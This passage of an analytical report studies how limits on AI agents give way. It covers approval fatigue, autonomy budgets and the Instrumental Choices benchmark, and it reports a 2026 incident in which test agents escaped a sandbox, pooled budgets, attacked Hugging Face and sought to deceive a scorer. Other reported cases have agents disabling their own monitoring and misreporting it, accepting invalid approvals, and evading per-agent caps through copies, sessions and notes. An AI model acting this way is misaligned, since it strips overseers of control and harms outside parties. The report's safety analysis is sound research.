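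When the model screened requests first, people had fewer to review and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8, but they blocked slightly less of the overreach. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

Nobody's money or data was at stake, which may have made people careless. Yan also counted an approval as a failure even if the person liked the idea. Someone who approves 12 dollars of travel insurance may want it, in which case the approval legitimately extends the task's scope. The difference between the rules and the model's screening wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the original sample gave a similar result.

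Eighteen requests are probably too few to show the effects of fatigue. The experiment may also overestimate how well real supervisors perform, because more than a third of its requests were bad. Someone who sees one bad request in 500 has much less reason to stay alert. Approving requests also takes up more of a person's time as agents get faster. If the storage agent makes 2,000 tool calls in six hours and a person spends 8 seconds on each, approving them takes nearly four and a half hours, so one person couldn't keep up with two such agents.

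Asking for approval limits an agent only if it waits for the answer. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. The harness therefore has to recognise which actions need approval and hold them. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by their consequences, and in a simulation of "never" rules it missed 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked.

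### Autonomy as a budget

If people can check only some actions, a firm has to decide where their attention is worth most. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, suggests treating autonomy as a privilege that draws on three budgets: money, risk and human attention. The firm compares possible plans *p* and chooses the one with the highest value of

*E*[*V*(*p*)] − λ*C*(*p*) − μ*E*[*L*(*p*)] − ν*H*(*p*)

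where *V* is the value of the work, *C* its cost, *L* the loss from failures and *H* the human attention it takes. The firm sets the weights λ, μ and ν, and any mandatory security rules still apply.

Suppose the storage firm measures everything in dollars and values attention at one dollar a minute.

| Approval required for | Value | Cost | Expected loss | Attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
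| Every change | 400 | 30 | 20 | 240 | 110 |
| Permanent deletions and plan changes | 400 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 290 |
| Nothing | 400 | 30 | 200 | 0 | 170 |

The firm's present arrangement has the lowest total. If a better model cut all three expected losses to a tenth, the totals would be 128, 344 and 350, and the firm would drop approvals altogether. So the formula helps a firm choose a level of autonomy but does not keep the firm at that level. The expected loss is also the hardest number to estimate, since a firm that has never lost its credentials has little to base it on. Bhati presents the scheme as a proposal to test and provides no original data.

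A fixed amount of attention is a firmer limit. If the company's only reviewer has two hours a day and each agent needs 20 minutes of approvals, the company can run six agents. To run a seventh, it has to hire another reviewer or require fewer approvals.

### Why people hand autonomy over

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could avoid much of the danger of advanced AI by building tools instead of agents. His example of such a *Tool AI* was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. Drexler later applied a similar idea to larger projects in his proposal for AI services.

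The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents would outcompete tools. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice, which is a serious handicap for fast work such as trading. Agents can also become more capable, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and what to compute next. Branwen argued that even if everyone agreed that tools were safer, people would have strong reasons to turn them into agents, so autonomy would grow without any system having to seize it.

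The history of coding software fits this well. Bhati cites a study of more than 100,000 developers in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate that autocomplete raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative rise reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, which they attribute to the human and organisational work that remains between writing code and shipping it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. A company in that position may gain more by dropping a human check than by using a faster model.

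Agents sometimes take autonomy that nobody gave them, as when GPT-6 Astra treated an automated reply as permission. Feng and colleagues also worry that a misaligned agent could gradually talk an inattentive user into approving risky actions. But in Claude Code, users turn on automatic approval themselves.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should stop short of full autonomy because the risks to people grow as users give up control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also reject full autonomy, except for a system whose effects are wholly contained and whose abilities are reliably aligned and significantly limited. Feng and colleagues are somewhat more permissive and think level 5 may be justified inside a sandbox, or where the material is so complex that human involvement would make the result worse.

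Approval can add errors in simple work too, if the agent is usually right. When Yan's participants had to approve every action, they blocked 60% of the overreaching ones but also about 6% of the necessary ones. If the storage agent made 1,000 requests, 10 of them mistaken, reviewers with those rates would stop 6 mistakes and refuse 58 good requests, raising the number of wrong outcomes from 10 to 62. Approval would still be worthwhile if a mistaken deletion did more than about ten times as much harm as a wrongly refused one. Deleting the firm's credentials would do that much harm but deleting duplicate photographs would not, so these errors are a reason to reserve approval for severe actions.

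### Finding out whether caps last

A firm can reasonably loosen a cap when its agents become more reliable, so rising autonomy alone doesn't show that Gwern was right. Researchers would have to find out whether firms also loosen caps where reliability hasn't improved. They could follow a few hundred firms through several generations of models, recording the agents' error rates and the share of each type of action that takes effect before a person approves it. If firms drop approvals mainly where errors have become rare or minor, the changes are sensible. If they drop approvals where error rates haven't changed, especially soon after a competitor has done so, voluntary caps are unlikely to last.

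The researchers also need to know whether reviewers refuse the requests they should refuse. With the firms' consent, they could plant harmless but clearly unauthorised requests among the real ones and count how many are refused. With 200 planted requests and a refusal rate of 60%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points. If the refusal rate fell to 10% over two years, the cap would have failed even though the written policy had stayed the same.

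Finally, they could measure the pressure directly by randomly assigning some teams to keep human approval for irreversible actions and letting other teams drop it. If the first group delivers nearly as much, firms can keep the cap and still compete with rivals that have none. That seems quite possible for coding work. Anthropic found that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, the storage agent's 2,000 tool calls would give a person 16 requests to consider in six hours. An agent whose main job is sending payments or emails would produce far more.

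## How the limits depend on each other and which give way first

Sixteen approval requests in six hours is a light load, but that is for one storage agent run once. Suppose the firm instead limits each session to 30 minutes and 100 actions, and lets the agent start a new session whenever one ends. A day has 48 half-hours, so the agent can take 4,800 actions a day. Ten copies can take 48,000, and at the same rate of irreversible actions they would send the firm's employee 384 approval requests a day. If the cap of 200 deletions also applies to each session, it never takes effect, because no session has more than 100 actions.

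Every session in this example stays within its limits. The total is

actions per day = copies × sessions per copy × actions per session

and a cap on one of the three factors doesn't restrict the other two. The firm can fix this by counting actions against the whole assignment, much as Ye and Tan's conservation law does for budgets. The harness then has to recognise all the copies and sessions as parts of one assignment, which is difficult if an agent can start separate programs with their own access keys.

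### Making up for one limit with another

| Limit | How an agent can make up for it | A limit that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Running time per session | Start new sessions and leave notes for them | One clock for the whole assignment |
| Running time for the assignment | Run more agents at once | A cap on total computation |
| Money or tokens per agent | Start more agents | A cap on what all the agents spend together |
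| Deletions per agent | Hand deletions to sub-agents | One shared count |
| A person's approval | Get approval from another agent | Approvals that only named people can give |

Using more computation can't always make up for having less time, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a job takes one agent six hours, and one of those hours is spent on steps that must happen in order. If the other five hours of work can be split evenly, ten agents need 1 + 5/10 = 1.5 hours, and a hundred need 1.05 hours. No number of agents working at the same speed can finish in less than an hour, so they couldn't meet a 30-minute limit.

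A limit of 30 minutes per *session* would not stop an agent from carrying out longer tasks if each session could read the previous one's notes. A session that spent 10 of its 100 actions reading notes would still have 90 for new work. If the firm wipes the notes, the agent can only do work that divides into pieces of 100 actions. That probably rules out writing a large program, but it still allows deleting 4,800 files.

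Notes can also make up for a short planning horizon. An agent that gives weight only to the current session can still carry out one step of a year-long plan if its task includes following instructions and another agent has left instructions for that step in a note.

Other limits support each other. A short running time makes task scope easier to check. At 8 seconds per action, a person can review a session of 100 actions in about 13 minutes. The person can then correct a misunderstanding before the agent repeats it, but only if the agent waits for the review before starting its next session. A narrow scope also makes approval easier, because an agent that can reach only one folder has fewer consequential actions to ask about.

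A tight limit can also give an agent a reason to break another one. If the storage agent has spent 49 of its 50 dollars with a thousand files still to compress, another department's account becomes useful to it. A tighter budget therefore makes the firm depend more on the agent keeping to its scope.

### Stated stakes and blocked routes

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measures how agents respond to this kind of pressure in seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that bypasses a rule. The prompt states the goal, and the agent discovers the shortcut from the files and tools around it.

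| Task | Limit the agent meets | Official procedure | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cloud services running despite a budget shortfall | Money | Scale services and request an extension | Take another team's credits without approval |
| Validate a financial report | Money | Reconcile the records | Transfer funds into a restricted reserve |
| Submit a training job before a deadline | Computing quota | Use the assigned account and request more quota | Use an account with higher privileges |
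| Continue a software release during maintenance | Permission to proceed | Release in stages and pause if blocked | Override the maintenance controls |
| Preserve a training run that is about to end to save money | Running time | Save a copy and request an extension | Disable the cost and shutdown controls |
| Finish analyses before a machine closes down | Running time | Submit through the official tool or request an extension | Interfere with the shutdown |
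| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Memory | Use the official handover queue | Leave hidden notes for later sessions |

Each task has eight variants that differ in things like the stated stakes, whether the rules forbid the shortcut, and whether the official procedure works. Ten models attempted every variant of every task three times, for 1,680 runs. A program checked the final state of the files and services to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut, and the researchers corrected two cases by hand.

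The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these, and each took it in about 17% of its runs. The other eight models took it in 2.2% of their runs, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did. Three tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases: the budget shortfall, the software release and the machine that was closing down.

The details of a task seem to matter more than the type of limit, so limits on money and running time aren't necessarily the weakest. The financial report also tests a limit on money, and the training run a limit on running time, but neither is among the three tasks that account for most of the cases.

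The variants are more informative. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the counts for the baseline and the blocked procedure, and the other counts can be calculated from the differences they report.

| Variant | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: rules forbid the shortcut, official procedure works | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 |
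| Baseline, with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, and it is useful | 17 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official procedure is blocked | 37 |

The overall rate of 5.1% therefore includes 18 runs in which the agent had permission and 14 in which the rules were vague. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. Even then, agents avoided the shortcut in more than four fifths of the runs, usually leaving the task unfinished.

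Raising the stated stakes made no measurable difference, but the official procedure still worked in those variants, so agents had no need to break a rule. Agents finished the task in 98.9% of runs where the procedure worked. The experiment never combined high stakes with a blocked procedure, so it does not show whether stakes matter once an agent is stuck.

The agents mostly tried to follow the rules before they broke them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records and confirmed that the agent had taken a shortcut to complete the task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of these the agent tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened a document stating the rule. When one budget task left a shortfall of 500 credits, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped.

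This supports part of the pessimists' case, since agents took a permitted shortcut far more often when it was useful. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. The violation rate was much higher in ScopeBench, where every goal lay outside the permitted scope, but its tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

Shortcuts on blocked tasks may be fairly simple to reduce. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three worst tasks, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs with a blocked procedure. Adding an official way to report the obstacle cut this to 4 of 18, as did reminding the agents of the policy or stating the rule in the prompt. The samples are small, but they suggest that a firm should give its agent an approved way to report that it can't complete a task.

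All seven tasks were short, involved one agent at a time and had no irreversible effects outside the test, so they can't show whether agents would use copies to get past a limit, or how well limits on impact and planning horizon hold.

### What failed in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing ran into blocked tasks on a much larger scale. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of these exercises had never been solved by any of the company's models. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages on a shared internal service. The 198 unsolved exercises made up 93% of the exercises discussed there.

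In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board. About 700 agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could deceive it. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

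| Dimension | What OpenAI had set | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Task scope | Use only the specified flaw, with no internet and no contact between agents | Agents broke all of these restrictions |
| Resource budget | A separate budget for each agent, some far larger than its products allow | Agents pooled their work and computing power |
| Planning horizon | No known limit | Many agents ran for days and worked on long projects |
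| Impact | No known separate cap, only isolation from outside systems | Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied private data |
| Autonomy | No approval step, and no automatic review or monitoring of reasoning | OpenAI detected suspicious activity six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended |

The resource budgets show how a limit on each agent can hold without limiting the group. One agent handed its findings to another that had the same exercise and a much larger remaining budget. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents also recruited others whose budgets were nearly spent to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own exercises but produce information for the rest. Hyland and colleagues warned that local guarantees can fail to hold for the whole system, and that happened here in a system nobody had designed as a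 group.

Large budgets also weakened the limit on scope. According to OpenAI's technical report, the longer a model could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. Smaller budgets would therefore probably have kept many agents from reaching it.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. OpenAI describes one that hesitated because the task didn't cover real systems, then took another agent's "GO" as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part. GPT-6 Astra later also treated an automated reply as permission, so a limit on autonomy needs to specify whose approval counts.

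Even a crude limit on running time would have helped. Wijk and colleagues report that many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They think an outside process probably ended these runs. Activity had fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

People's decisions mattered at least as much as the agents' persistence. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that the software and instructions from its products could cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99%. OpenAI staff had seen agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it did not need to be stopped. OpenAI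 repaired the shared service after an outage in early July and restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

These accounts leave some uncertainty. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they had six days at the company and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, even though agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the evidence on that comes from OpenAI.

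### What has emerged since October

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI has since replayed the incident with its expanded monitoring system to test whether closer monitoring would have made a difference. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had already studied the incident closely. The system also flagged a separate escape during training in September within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

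An agent that misunderstands the scope of its task can also weaken the monitoring that limits its autonomy. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two October cases in which agents interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to do this. One agent had been told not to send messages while searching a chat history, and it later took this as a reason to turn off alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor while moving a program, then told the user it hadn't.

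California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face incident and others. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.

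### What wears each limit down

A limit can give way because an agent gets past it during a run, because a newer model can do more within it, or because people relax it. The evidence for each cause differs across the five dimensions.

| Dimension | Optimisation within a run | Growing capability between models | People's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task scope | Good evidence, especially when permitted routes fail | Mixed evidence on whether stronger models break scope more often | Good evidence: vague instructions and weak isolation |
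| Resource budget | Little evidence against a well-built outside cap, but agents have pooled separate budgets | Good evidence: the same computation achieves more each year | Some evidence: very large budgets for tests |
| Planning horizon | Toy games, and hints from the Hugging Face incident | No direct measurements | Developers train agents on longer tasks, with unknown effects on the horizon |
| Impact | Toy worlds, with no general measure tested in real work | Indirect evidence: stronger models complete more attacks | Some evidence: agents have more tools that change things |
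| Autonomy | Some evidence: agents accept invalid approvals and disable alerts | Some evidence: a newer model's reasoning is harder to monitor | Good evidence: automatic approval and unattended tests |

People's decisions are the clearest reason that limits on autonomy give way. Experienced users turn on automatic approval to save time, and OpenAI removed safeguards to measure maximum ability. Neither decision required an agent to defeat a limit. These decisions also come before the run begins, so a limit on autonomy can be gone before the agent can test the other limits.

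Human oversight could weaken as models become more capable, even if people keep every check in place. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, compared with earlier models. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's complaint also cites later OpenAI research which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A monitor that works well on the records from July may therefore work less well on a newer model.

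Agents tend to exceed their task scope during a run, and are more likely to do so when a task is blocked. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident had already been through months of training that sometimes rewarded them for getting around obstacles. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model. In one case, an agent copied the hidden program it was supposed to recreate and received a high reward. Training that makes a model more capable can therefore also increase its tendency to exceed its scope, so the two causes are hard to separate.

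The test's scoring may have added to the problem. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), a summary of a *Fortune* article, reports an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors, who found that an agent that admitted failure got the same mark as one caught cheating. A stuck agent therefore could not lower its mark by trying to cheat. The simplest of the reward rules that Lamb and colleagues compared has the same flaw. OpenAI now says it is expanding training that rewards agents for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely.

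A budget is the most durable of the three limits that researchers have tested on real agents, provided the agent can't alter the cap and the cap covers all its copies. Such a cap still holds as agents become more capable, but it restricts them less, as is also true of the legal thresholds on training computation. If a newer model needs half as many tokens for each task and the price per token stays the same, 50 dollars buys twice as much work, including twice as much unwanted work.

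Nobody yet knows where the planning horizon falls in this order. The best hint comes from the Hugging Face incident, where some agents set up automatic messages that would reach the message board after their runs had ended. An agent that gave weight only to its own run would have had no reason of its own to do this. But other agents were handing out assignments and applying pressure, so these agents may have been following instructions. A test with delayed gains could distinguish these explanations, provided no other agent sent messages during the test.

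Impact is just as hard to place in the order of failure, because developers rarely limit it directly. OpenAI relied on isolation to keep the agents' effects inside the test, and once the isolation failed, no known cap remained on how much they could change. The incident therefore doesn't show whether an impact measure would have held.

Testing how all five limits interact would take a larger experiment than *Instrumental Choices*. If researchers set each limit to either tight or loose, there would be 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations. With seven tasks, ten models and three attempts at each task, each combination would need 210 runs, for a total of 6,720. For every run, researchers would record the agent's total resource use, including what it used through new sessions, copies and other people's accounts. If tightening the cap on one agent's tokens left total token use unchanged, the agents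 would have made up for it with copies. The planning horizon would be the hardest limit to include, since changing it means training a separate version of each model.
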